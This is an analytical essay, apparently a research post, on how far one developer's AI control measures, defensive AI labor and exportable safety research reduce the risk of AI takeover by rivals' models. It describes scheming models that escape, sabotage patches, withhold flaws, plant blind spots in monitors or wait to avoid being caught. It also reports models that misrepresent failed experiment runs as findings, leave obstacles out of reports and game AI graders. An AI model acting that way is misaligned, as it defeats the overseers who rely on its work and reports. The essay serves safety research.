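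Most of this arrangement depends on the treaty, so it is limited evidence of what control can achieve by itself. Each country sends inspectors to the other's data centers. Developers can be careful because their rivals have to slow down too. Hardly any non-adopters remain, apart from secret projects using chips that inspectors fail to find, which Astral Codex Ten estimates at about 1.5% of existing chips. A company that adopted control alone could guard its own data centers but would have none of these other protections.

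The plans also differ greatly in how much time and safety research they provide. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes a comparison by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario. Under Plan A, about six years pass between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over, and safety work receives a million researcher-years. Under Plan D, which *AI 2040* describes as a race at nearly full speed, the gap is about one year and safety work receives 200 researcher-years. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

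The step from Plan D to Plan C comes closest to one developer deciding to be careful. By Lifland's estimates, it reduces the risk of takeover from 75% to 60%. But the careful company in Plan C is the leader, which may account for more than an equal share of the risk, and that company slows down for at least a month. Some of the 15-point reduction would come from the delay and the extra safety research, and the estimates do not separate these from the effect of control.

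The authors' risk estimates differ by more than that reduction. According to Hamamoto, Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under Plan C at about 20%, while two of his coauthors put it at roughly 70%. For Plan D, the estimates range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90%. Even Plan A now looks worse than it did in 2025, with estimates from 19% to 30%.

An estimate that isolates the effect of control would have to hold the lead, the delay and the amount of safety research fixed. For Plan C, this would mean comparing two leading companies that slow down for the same number of months and do the same research, where only one has control measures that a scheming model would struggle to defeat.

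## Can controlled AI labor defend against a rival's escaped model?

An adopter can use its own models to make the outside world harder for a rival's escaped model to exploit, even though it can't apply control measures to the rival's models. In the five-developer example, cutting each rival's risk by a fifth did slightly more good than making the adopter's own models four times safer. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones.

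Defense consists of fixing software flaws before an escaped model can use them, detecting the model, denying it computers and money, and responding once someone finds it. Public evidence is plentiful for the first task and thin for the other three. It shows how much defensive work AI can do, but not whether control measures would catch a scheming model doing that work.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

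The best-documented effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software before similarly capable models became widely available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

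Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Later figures still showed a gap between flaws found and flaws fixed. By November the project had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 4,866 to maintainers and listed 217 (0.6% of the candidates) as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a higher count from Anthropic's disclosure program, with 629 patches for 5,087 flaws, or about 12%. In September, Garrity (2026)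 had noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's public dashboard and its detailed ledger gave different numbers of fixes.

People have to check each report, and many turn out to matter less than the model's ratings suggested. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

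Fixes come much faster when the organization that finds a flaw also owns the code. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November release, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei, quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*, calls this representative of what AI is finding across the industry. The figure doesn't show how many of the issues were serious. The fixes make it harder for Anthropic's models to escape or for outsiders to steal them, but they don't secure a rival's computers.

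An adopter's models can therefore do a great deal of searching for software flaws, but repairs still depend on software companies and volunteers, and partly on governments. The US standards agency NIST adds technical detail to public records of flaws, but it can no longer do so for every new flaw and now puts the most important first, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

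It is also unclear how much of the searching requires the newest models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend on a combination of about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly because it was better at turning known flaws into working attacks. The gain in finding flaws was harder to establish. Across 21 notable organizations, published counts of serious flaws were 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

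The results from curl support that reading. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, of low severity. Epoch AI thought the model's clearer advantages over earlier ones were that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. If older models can do most of the searching, an adopter can give that job to models it trusts more and keep the suspect model for work that only it can do.

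### How far does a head start go?

An adopter's model may be able to find flaws before a rival's model catches up and can exploit them. Glasswing gives one realistic length for this head start. Its partners got Mythos Preview on April 7, 63 days before Anthropic released the next model of that class on June 9.

Writing a patch takes 14 of those days, at Anthropic's average. Installing it takes longer. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations in 2025 and found that the median time to fully patch a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities was 43 days, up from 32 the year before (CyberScoop). Together, the two steps take 57 days, which leaves the defender six days to find, check and report a flaw if the typical organization is to be patched in time.

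A longer lead gives the defender much more time to search. A lead of 93 days, which Raschka estimated for the best open-weight model, would leave 36 days. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos Preview was four to five months of normal progress ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing attacks, and a four-month lead would leave about nine weeks.

These figures probably overstate how quickly defenders fix flaws. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, so the 43-day median presumably covers only those. Attackers were also known to be using the listed flaws, which gave organizations a strong reason to hurry.

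Publishing a patch can also end the head start early, because comparing the old and new code reveals the flaw. In tests described in Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026), Mythos Preview produced its first working attack on Firefox within an hour of a patch appearing. Users could not get the fixed release for another 18 days. Attackers used to be slower. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. Defenders have not sped up to match. Verizon found that 60% to 70% of known exploited flaws were still unfixed a week after detection, according to Security Point Break (2026).

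Some of the delay comes from rules and habits that people can change. In November the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Oracle has moved from quarterly to monthly security updates. Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for serious flaws from the usual 90 days to 30 in January 2027. A shorter period pushes maintainers to act sooner, but it exposes users of any project that can't fix the flaw in time.

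### Detecting a rogue model

An escaped model leaves records on other people's systems. AI can read far more of these records than human analysts can, and it can write rules that flag similar activity elsewhere. It is hard to judge from public tests how well AI does this, because only one of the benchmarks Epoch AI collected is explicitly about defense. In that test, from Microsoft, models read reports on known threats and write detection rules, which are scored on how well they work.

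Real intrusions suggest that defenders will catch some attackers quickly and others late. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) covers two cases that Google disclosed in the same week in November. In the first, an AI agent turned newly released patches into attacks and launched them with no human involved. In the second, a suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting an unknown flaw in VMware's server-management software for more than two months before a fix came out. An escaped model trying to keep running would have good reason to exploit unknown flaws too.

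Most of the records the adopter would need belong to cloud companies, banks and victims, who may have legal or commercial reasons not to share them. Carlsmith mentions monitoring computing use worldwide for signs of rogue AI, which would require cloud providers and probably several governments to cooperate.

Defenders also need to know what to look for. Eric Capuano, who directs security operations at Black Hills Information Security, said in Global Security Mag's *Pacing AI innovation?* that AI companies should have to report incidents in enough technical detail for others to build detections. He said defenders learned to deal with ransomware from accounts of real attacks, not from testing before release. A developer that neglects control may not have those details to report.

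### Denying it computers and money

AI labor can help companies that sell computing power or move money detect customers who misrepresent who they are. A bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. A cloud company could use similar checks to find accounts that pay with stolen cards or hide who is renting large numbers of AI chips.

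This is one anecdote about ordinary fraud, and there is little public evidence on whether such checks would stop a capable model that had prepared for them. AI chips are scarce and most are in data centers with identifiable owners, which helps defenders. A developer that also runs a cloud business, such as Google, can check its own customers, but other developers can only offer tools and warnings.

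Coverage matters more here than it does for detection. If nine cloud companies refuse a suspicious customer and a tenth accepts, the model still gets computing power. A government can require checks from every provider in its territory, but a model could look for providers elsewhere, so some of this work depends on international agreement.

### Responding once someone finds it

After a victim or cloud company finds an escaped model, AI can trace which machines the model touched, search other systems for the same signs of intrusion, and draft a fix for the flaw the model used. Speed is the main benefit, since the model may be copying itself while people investigate.

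The machines' owners still have to disconnect them, replace stolen passwords and restore clean software. An adopter generally can't legally break into someone else's computer to remove an intruder, even a dangerous one. If the owner refuses or can't be reached, the police or a court has to act, and a copy abroad may need action by a foreign government. The rival could help by explaining how its model behaves and what access the model had, if it admits the escape.

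Defenders can arrange some of this in advance. AI companies restrict their models' help with hacking, and those restrictions can hinder legitimate defense. Anthropic has a program that lets vetted security professionals use its models without some of these restrictions. An escaped model would face no such restrictions, so defenders who had to apply for access during an attack would lose time.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

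The hope behind this work is that a defender with AI as good as the attacker's can keep up. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, examined a general form of that idea in a 2019 essay, *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the other 99%. The assumption is that the aligned AI can copy any strategy the misaligned AI uses to gain long-term influence, and so gain influence for humans in proportion to their starting resources. The misaligned AI would then end up with about 1% of the influence.

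The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from an argument in game theory, in which one player does at least as well as another by copying the other's strategy. Christiano called it an assumption because he saw several ways it could fail. If it holds, an escaped model is in a weak position, because its opponents start with nearly all the resources.

Christiano's conclusion looks least secure where attack is easier than defense. If a misaligned model hijacks a hospital's computers, hijacking other computers in return does nothing for the hospital. Defenders who patch 99% of a million servers still leave 10,000 open, and an attacker needs only those. Losing 10,000 servers would not necessarily refute the conclusion, which is about shares of influence and allows for some successful attacks. But such losses become a serious problem if a model with 1% of the resources can do far more than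 1% of the possible damage.

The balance between attack and defense may also change with time and spending. In AISI's tests, models kept getting further into a simulated network as their computing budgets grew. TechRadar's *Claude Mythos turns years of security research into 20-hour AI exploits* asks whether defenders must therefore spend more on searching for flaws than attackers do. A large developer could easily outspend a newly escaped model, and software companies can search their code before releasing it. Curl's experience suggests that a well-audited program eventually has few serious flaws left to find. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer in the long run. It regards the present, when flaws are found quickly but patched slowly, as the dangerous period, and a model that escapes in 2027 would arrive during it.

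The assumption is also less plausible because defenders obey laws and an escaped model doesn't. The model can steal computers, impersonate people and ignore privacy rules, while a developer has to ask permission, verify its findings and wait for disclosure periods to end. Christiano's argument requires only that humans have some strategy that works as well, which could be a legal one. A developer can buy the computers that a model would have to steal, and can ask a court to seize machines it isn't allowed to enter itself. Groups that operate openly and lawfully can also sign contracts, share warnings and call the police. But legal methods are slower, and an attack may be over in days.

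### When the defender's own model is a suspect

Christiano's assumption is about aligned AI, but an adopter of control doesn't know whether its AI is aligned. That uncertainty is a bigger departure from the assumption than the extra resources needed for supervision. If checking doubled the resources needed for every task, a 99-to-1 advantage in resources would shrink to about 50 to 1, which is still very large. The advantage could disappear if the defender's own model were helping the attacker.

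A scheming model could sabotage defensive work while appearing useful. It might report most flaws but withhold a few, write a patch that closed one hole and opened another, or ignore signs of the escaped model. Carlsmith warns that AI systems used to harden an environment might leave vulnerabilities on purpose. He calls it "extremely dicey" to rely on untrusted AI labor to contain superintelligent systems, but is more hopeful about using it to contain earlier systems. The two models could cooperate without sharing goals, since each might expect to gain from weaker human defenses.

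Some defensive work is much easier to check than the rest:

- **Reports of flaws.** If the model supplies a working demonstration, a person or a trusted program can run it in isolation and see whether the flaw is real.
- **Flaws the model keeps quiet about.** Nobody can review a report that doesn't exist, but other models can search the same code. The OpenSSH team has seen a number of cases in which a different researcher independently rediscovered a flaw that AI had found. A second search would therefore catch some withheld flaws, especially if it used a different developer's model.
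- **Patches.** A reviewer has to understand what the new code does, including in situations the tests don't cover. A planted flaw could be small and look like an honest mistake.

Removing code is safer than adding it. In October Anthropic used Claude to look for ways to shrink the attack surface (the parts of a program that an attacker can reach) of 25 open-source projects, and Claude flagged 493 issues (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). The researcher Halvar Flake called reducing attack surface "the one thing that reliably works". The task also suits a suspect model, because a reviewer can usually check that a deletion is harmless more easily than they can check a page of new code.

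Checking takes time that defenders may not have. In the 63-day example, adding one week to review each patch would turn six days of slack into a one-day shortfall, even if searching took no time. Human review is already the bottleneck. By early October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

Organizations under this pressure may check less. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install security patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing and testing them. Customers who face an attack within hours may be right to accept that. But if the model writing the patches were scheming, unreviewed patches would give it one of its best opportunities to cause harm, because its code would run on many organizations' machines at once.

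### Does AI defense mean handing AI more power?

A deeper objection is that using AI to defend against AI gives people a reason to keep increasing the defending AI's power. An escaped model acts faster than humans can approve countermeasures, so defenders remove the approval steps. The next escaped model is stronger, so they deploy a stronger defender with wider access. Since nobody can prove that every copy of an escaped model is gone, there may never be a safe time to stop. A misaligned defender that wanted more responsibility could get it this way without breaking any rules.

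Most useful defense doesn't require giving AI much authority. A model can search code without permission to change it, and people can decide which fixes to install. A fix keeps working after the model that wrote it is switched off. Defenders are currently short of people to check and install fixes, and giving models more authority would not change that. Capuano advises companies to give each AI agent the narrowest permissions that let it do its job, and to require human approval for anything that deletes data, moves money or touches live systems until the agent has a long enough record.

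The reply works well for prevention but less well during a fast attack, when waiting for a person could mean losing the network. People could approve in advance a few emergency actions that a model may take by itself, preferably reversible ones such as disconnecting a machine. These actions would still give a scheming model some power to cause disruption. Doing more preventive work before an attack reduces how much defenders have to leave to a model during it.

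### A model that never leaves

External defense does very little against a misaligned model that stays on its developer's computers, where outsiders can't see what it is doing or switch it off. Patching the world's software doesn't remove access the developer has already given the model, and the model has no outside accounts or machines for defenders to cut off.

A model's own developer has to install the measures that would help. After the July attack, OpenAI began running monitors on its models in most internal settings, including every internal use that gives them tools, and it now favors training frontier models without live internet access (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)). A competitor could offer monitoring software to a non-adopter, or use its own models to find flaws in that software, but it couldn't make the non-adopter turn the software on or act on the alerts.

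External defense would matter again if the model tried to leave, or attacked other organizations from inside as the July agents did. It therefore reduces a rival's total risk more when more of that risk involves the outside world. Suppose half of each rival's 4% risk comes from escape, and better defenses halve that portion. Each rival's risk falls to 3%, and the total in the example with one adopter and four independent rivals falls from 15.9% to 12.4%. If only a quarter of each rival's risk comes from escape, the same defenses reduce the total to 14.1%.

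## Can controlled AI labor produce safety research that rivals would use?

Outside defenses can't reach a misaligned model that stays on its developer's computers, but safety research can if that developer's staff use it. An adopter could have its controlled models write a better monitor, design a test for hidden goals or find a safer way to train, and then give the result away.

### From a controlled model to a rival's practice

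A result has to get through four stages. The model produces it, people check it, the adopter publishes it or passes it on, and the rival uses it.

At the first stage, the model may not be capable enough, or it may be scheming and do poor work on purpose. Control measures can catch some sabotage, but they don't help when a model gets the answer wrong unintentionally.

Some results are much easier to check than others. Researchers can test a monitor by planting known bad actions in a set of logs and counting how many it flags. No such test exists for an argument that a training method will keep a far more capable model honest, because nobody has such a model yet.

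An adopter that publishes its safety research must decide how much to reveal. In November, Anthropic withheld much of an outside report on how AI speeds up its research. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Publishing a safety method carries the same risk if it means describing how the company trains its models. The adopter could share such a method privately with a rival's safety team, but then fewer outsiders could check it.

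The rival may still not use the research. Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that a careless developer might distrust research done elsewhere, or keep its teams so separate that safety staff can't install anything in another team's systems. It might also move its most advanced work into a small secret project that the safety staff don't know about. The developer is more likely to adopt measures that improve its main product, perhaps by catching users' attempts to make the model break its rules. One commenter thought that almost every useful measure disrupts someone's work, but made a partial exception for reviewing a model's internal use after the fact, especially if the same review gives the developer something else it wants.

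Research by a suspect model gives a rival one more reason to hesitate. If the adopter's model is scheming, a monitor it wrote might contain a deliberate blind spot, and every developer that installed the monitor would have the same one. Rivals therefore have good reason to prefer results they can verify for themselves:

| Result | How a rival can check it | What it costs the rival to use |
|---|---|---|
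| Monitoring software | Run it on its own logs with planted bad actions | Some computing power, and staff to read the alerts |
| A test for dangerous behavior | Run it on models whose behavior it already knows | Little, unless a bad score means delaying a release |
| A warning that a safety method fails | Repeat the experiment | Little if it has another method, a lot if it doesn't |
| A new training method | Train models with and without it | Computing power, time and perhaps some capability |
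| Proof that the adopter's safeguards hold its own model | It can't, without the same model and safeguards | Building similar safeguards and testing them from scratch |

The items in the upper rows transfer best. They also leave the rival's model unchanged, so they make misbehavior easier to notice but not less likely.

The benefit of a result depends heavily on which rivals use it. Suppose the adopter has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, two careful rivals have 2% each and two careless ones have 6% each. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 16.0%. A result that halves the risk from each rival that uses it lowers this to 14.3% if only the careful rivals use it, and to 10.5% if only the careless ones do. Careful developers are presumably more likely to use such results, so counting how many companies have adopted a method would overstate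 its benefit.

### Shlegeris's advice

Shlegeris calls work that other companies can adopt "exportable research". In *Ten people on the inside*, he suggests that when an irresponsible company is in the lead, the responsible companies behind it should maybe prioritize safety research that the leader can adopt over reducing the risk from their own models.

The earlier example with one dominant developer supports him. There, a follower that made its own models four times safer lowered the total risk from 18.8% to 17.6%. If its research instead cut the leader's risk by only a tenth, from 12% to 10.8%, the total would fall to 17.7%. Cutting the leader's risk by about 15% would lower the total as much as eliminating the follower's own risk.

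The follower would still need some control, because its research would come from models it doesn't trust. Its models are also weaker than the leader's, and it can't study the model its research is supposed to make safer, so a monitor that catches everything the follower's model tries could miss what the leader's model does.

Shlegeris considers a careless company with several equally capable competitors, all with models good enough to do safety research. The careful competitors can produce results that everyone can use, but only the careless company's staff can install safeguards there. He therefore advises those staff to concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and to give up on using its models for research that others could do elsewhere.

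He also wants people at other AI companies or independent organizations to help those few staff achieve much more. The staff can use even a complicated method if their own team handles all the complexity and nobody else is inconvenienced. Redwood Research works on control partly because it expects many control techniques to meet that condition.

### How much research can AI models do?

The advice assumes that models can do research worth exporting. The most detailed public evidence on AI research labor inside a frontier developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 key people.

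METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR based this partly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the extracts quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

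METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of it comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

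Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, users of its best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group it studied, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their gains from AI. Even if the twelvefold estimate is accurate for individual tasks, the overall gain could be much smaller because work may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for someone to decide what to try next.

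Most of the speed-up came from models assisting people rather than working alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labor. Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment, but it lags far behind them in judging which goals are worth pursuing.

To measure how far models fall short when they have to do a whole job, Epoch AI gave six of them 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results as it would an employee's (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this still counts as failure because a person has to find and fix each mistake. In a second round in November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%,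 but none of the six models met the standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

One of the October tasks closely resembled safety research, much of which consists of running experiments on AI models. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set the models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Hong and colleagues noticed the error because they examined the setup, but a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed the finding.

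The models would not be good reviewers of such work either. In the November round, they preferred their own output to better work by humans. A related problem is that OpenAI's newest models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He also finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

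### Wentworth's case against control research

A model can make any of these mistakes without scheming, but control research is mostly about scheming. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) bases the best-known criticism of the field, *The Case Against AI Control Research*, on this mismatch.

Wentworth simplifies the future into two stages, early transformative AI of roughly human ability and then superintelligence. He thinks superintelligence will very probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has already solved hard technical problems in aligning it. He accepts that early AI might scheme successfully and finds the common estimates of 2% to 20% sensible. But he thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligence, so the important question about early AI is whether it solves its successors' alignment problems.

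He expects it to produce "slop" instead, meaning work that looks fine at first but is wrong. In the scenario he considers most typical, a company asks its models how to align a superintelligence and gets a plausible but wrong answer. Its researchers can't test the answer on a superintelligence without risking catastrophe, and they have only worked with weaker systems. They believe the problem is solved, and the company builds the superintelligence.

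Several obvious precautions fail in his account. The researchers might ask the model to attack its own proposal, but arguments that merely convince them are easier to find than a real solution. They might examine the model and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but its answer could still be wrong. A model that tends to flatter its users might come up with clever reasons why the team's favorite idea will work.

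He also doubts that methods developed on today's models will carry over to later ones. His example is a future system whose written reasoning is as long as the records of a whole simulated society, so people could read only a small fraction of it. Some of that reasoning would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned, and those discussions might have little connection with what the system did. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would then stop being useful, both to the adopter and to every rival that had copied it.

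Wentworth thinks that adding more generations between early AI and superintelligence wouldn't fix the plan, because each generation would have to get the next one to do good alignment research. A mistake at any step could spoil everything after it.

His argument implies that exported research could do harm. If a careful developer published a wrong solution, a careless rival could cite it to justify building a more powerful model, and the careful developer's reputation would make the mistake more persuasive. A monitor that misses things does less damage of this kind, as long as the rival doesn't treat it as proof of safety.

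### Shlegeris's reply

In a reply to Wentworth's post, Shlegeris called it a reasonable account of control's main limitations but a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He said that stopping early schemers from escaping or massively sabotaging research seemed "quite robustly good" for reducing risk. He had not published a detailed estimate of how good, partly because it depends on complicated forecasts, such as whether escaped models would push developers into building a superintelligence they can't control.

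He also defined the field more broadly than Wentworth had. He wrote that control includes getting useful research out of scheming models, though Redwood had until then mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that was simpler. He wanted people to work on getting good research from models that aren't scheming as well, but regarded that as a separate problem that might need different techniques. The slop Wentworth described falls mainly under that second problem.

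Some of the disagreement is about how large the later danger is. Suppose early schemers have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and superintelligence has a 90% chance of causing one if humanity gets that far. Perfect control of the early schemers would lower the total risk only from 91% to 90%. If the later risk were 30%, perfect control would lower the total from 37% to 30%, a reduction seven times as large.

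Better research could matter more than either. In the bleak case, research that cut the later risk from 90% to 80% would lower the total from 91% to 82%. Control helps produce such research if scheming models would otherwise have sabotaged it, but helps little if the models were honest and made mistakes.

About eight months later, Wentworth traced their disagreement to a different premise. He expects scheming in early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth wrote that neither of them had argued for his side in depth, and that he was content to leave the disagreement there.

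The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle which view is right. The Epoch AI results fit Wentworth's prediction that models will do worst where their work is hardest to check. But the July attack showed that models will also deliberately work around oversight, even without a long-term plan to seize power, and a developer that ignored this could lose control of the models doing its research. In practice, poor work and sabotage may be hard to tell apart, because a scheming model would want the flaw in a sabotaged experiment to look like an honest mistake. A reviewer who repeats experiments from scratch would therefore catch some of both.

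### Does the same labor speed up capabilities more?

One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that even if the research is good, developers will use any technique for getting useful work out of AI at least as eagerly to build stronger AI as to improve safety. Alignment research would move faster, but so would capabilities research, so alignment research would be no closer to finishing first.

The effect depends on the difference between the two speed-ups. Suppose solving a safety problem and making the next big jump in capability would each take 12 months without AI help. If AI makes capabilities research twice as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast, the more capable model arrives after six months and the safety solution after eight.

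Much of the evidence suggests that capabilities work gains more from AI labor than safety work does. The doubling METR measured on well-specified tasks was in how fast models improve, not in how fast they become safer. In Epoch AI's test, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that models usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimization tasks. Much of capabilities research consists of such tasks, since researchers can check whether a change to the training code raises a benchmark score.

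Parts of safety research have clear scores too. Researchers can count how many planted attacks a monitor catches, or how often a second team gets around it. AI should speed up this work about as much as it speeds up capabilities research. This work includes the monitors and tests that rivals could most easily adopt. AI will probably help least with theories of how to align much more capable systems, which Wentworth considers the most important part of safety research.

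Shlegeris accepted that the objection might be right, but said it counts against anything that gives developers more options in that period. He still thinks it is a good bet to develop methods that let developers get more use out of AI for the same risk. Another participant suggested that control in particular might favor safety, because a scheming model would be more likely to deliberately underperform in safety research than in capabilities research. Control would then recover more lost safety work than lost capabilities work. The commenter who had raised the objection wasn't convinced, arguing that a future superintelligence might destroy earlier AI models along with humanity, which would give a scheming model its own reason to want alignment solved. They added that poor capabilities work may be easier to notice than poor safety work.

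For an adopter with careless rivals, the objection affects which methods to share. A method for getting honest work out of a suspect model would let a rival do safer research, but the rival would probably choose to research capabilities. A monitor that only raises alarms gives less of a boost to that research. The adopter could also offset part of the gap by moving some of its own computing power to safety.

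### Can the safety work finish in time?

In Redwood Research's illustrative timetable, controlled models speed up research thirtyfold, so 30 years of work takes one year. The same work would take 15 years at METR's twofold speedup, and two and a half years at the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported. These comparisons are loose, because METR measured capabilities and the 30 years was only an example, but they still suggest that models in late 2026 are well short of the productivity the timetable assumes.

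That could change quickly. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it warned that it might have missed one. Naam is more skeptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much weaker performance on real work than benchmarks imply. He also argues that the length of the tasks OpenAI's models complete reliably grew far more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts predicted. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less, so his figures don't directly contradict METR's.

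Continued acceleration may not give the adopter more time. A follower that is three months behind catches up in six weeks if it doubles its pace while the leader pauses development to do safety work. If only the adopter doubled its pace, it would pull ahead, but other developers would probably soon speed up too. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first released model that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

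A developer may also be slow to notice how much AI is speeding up its research. Anthropic said in August that its models had not doubled the pace of its research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

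Smaller projects are more realistic than 30 years of research. Suppose a new monitor takes six months to develop without AI, one month to check, and two months for a rival to install, for a total of nine months. If AI doubles the speed of development, the total falls to six months. If AI makes development thirty times faster, the total falls to a little over three months, nearly all of it spent on checking and installation.

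Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. If a careless rival moved that fast, a three-month delay would mean that a monitor designed for its current model arrived one or two models late. The adopter could shorten the delay by agreeing on formats and access with the rival's safety staff beforehand, so that new monitors were quick to install. It could also favor tests that the rival can rerun on each new model over findings about a single model.

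## Does one developer's example or evidence change what rivals do?

A developer that adopts AI control could remove far more risk if its rivals adopted it too. Defensive tools and safety research don't change rivals' decisions, but the developer can encourage adoption in two ways without a law. It can catch a model attempting harm and show others the evidence. It can also use a control practice openly and stay competitive, so that recruits, customers, journalists and lawmakers come to expect the same of other developers.

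Even a small chance of persuading every rival to adopt control is worth a lot. In the example where five developers share a 20% chance of misalignment, one adopter removes 1.2 points of total risk by controlling its own models. Persuading the other four to do the same would remove another 7.7 points, so a 16% chance of persuading them is worth as much as the adopter's own control. In the bleaker version, where uncontrolled models have an 80% chance of success, a 10% chance of persuading them is worth over thirty times as much as the adopter's own control. Both figures hold only if the rivals change course before one of their models causes a catastrophe.

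### A caught model as evidence

Redwood Research counts catching a scheming model as a success largely because of the evidence it would provide. Before a catch, people inside a company can reasonably disagree about whether scheming is real, and a recorded attempt would largely settle the question. In Redwood's *Catching AIs red-handed*, Greenblatt and Shlegeris added that such evidence might make strong domestic policy or international cooperation more likely. A catch at one company could then restrain its rivals, because a government that had seen the evidence could act on all of them.

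Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that findings about a model's internal workings are unlikely to persuade many people, and that someone probably has to observe the model doing something egregiously bad. But a scheming model that expects to get caught has good reason to wait, and Shlegeris thinks such a model might attempt escape only rarely. A developer with very good control could therefore have no such behavior to show rivals, who couldn't tell whether its model was waiting or wasn't scheming at all.

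### Would a catch make anyone slow down?

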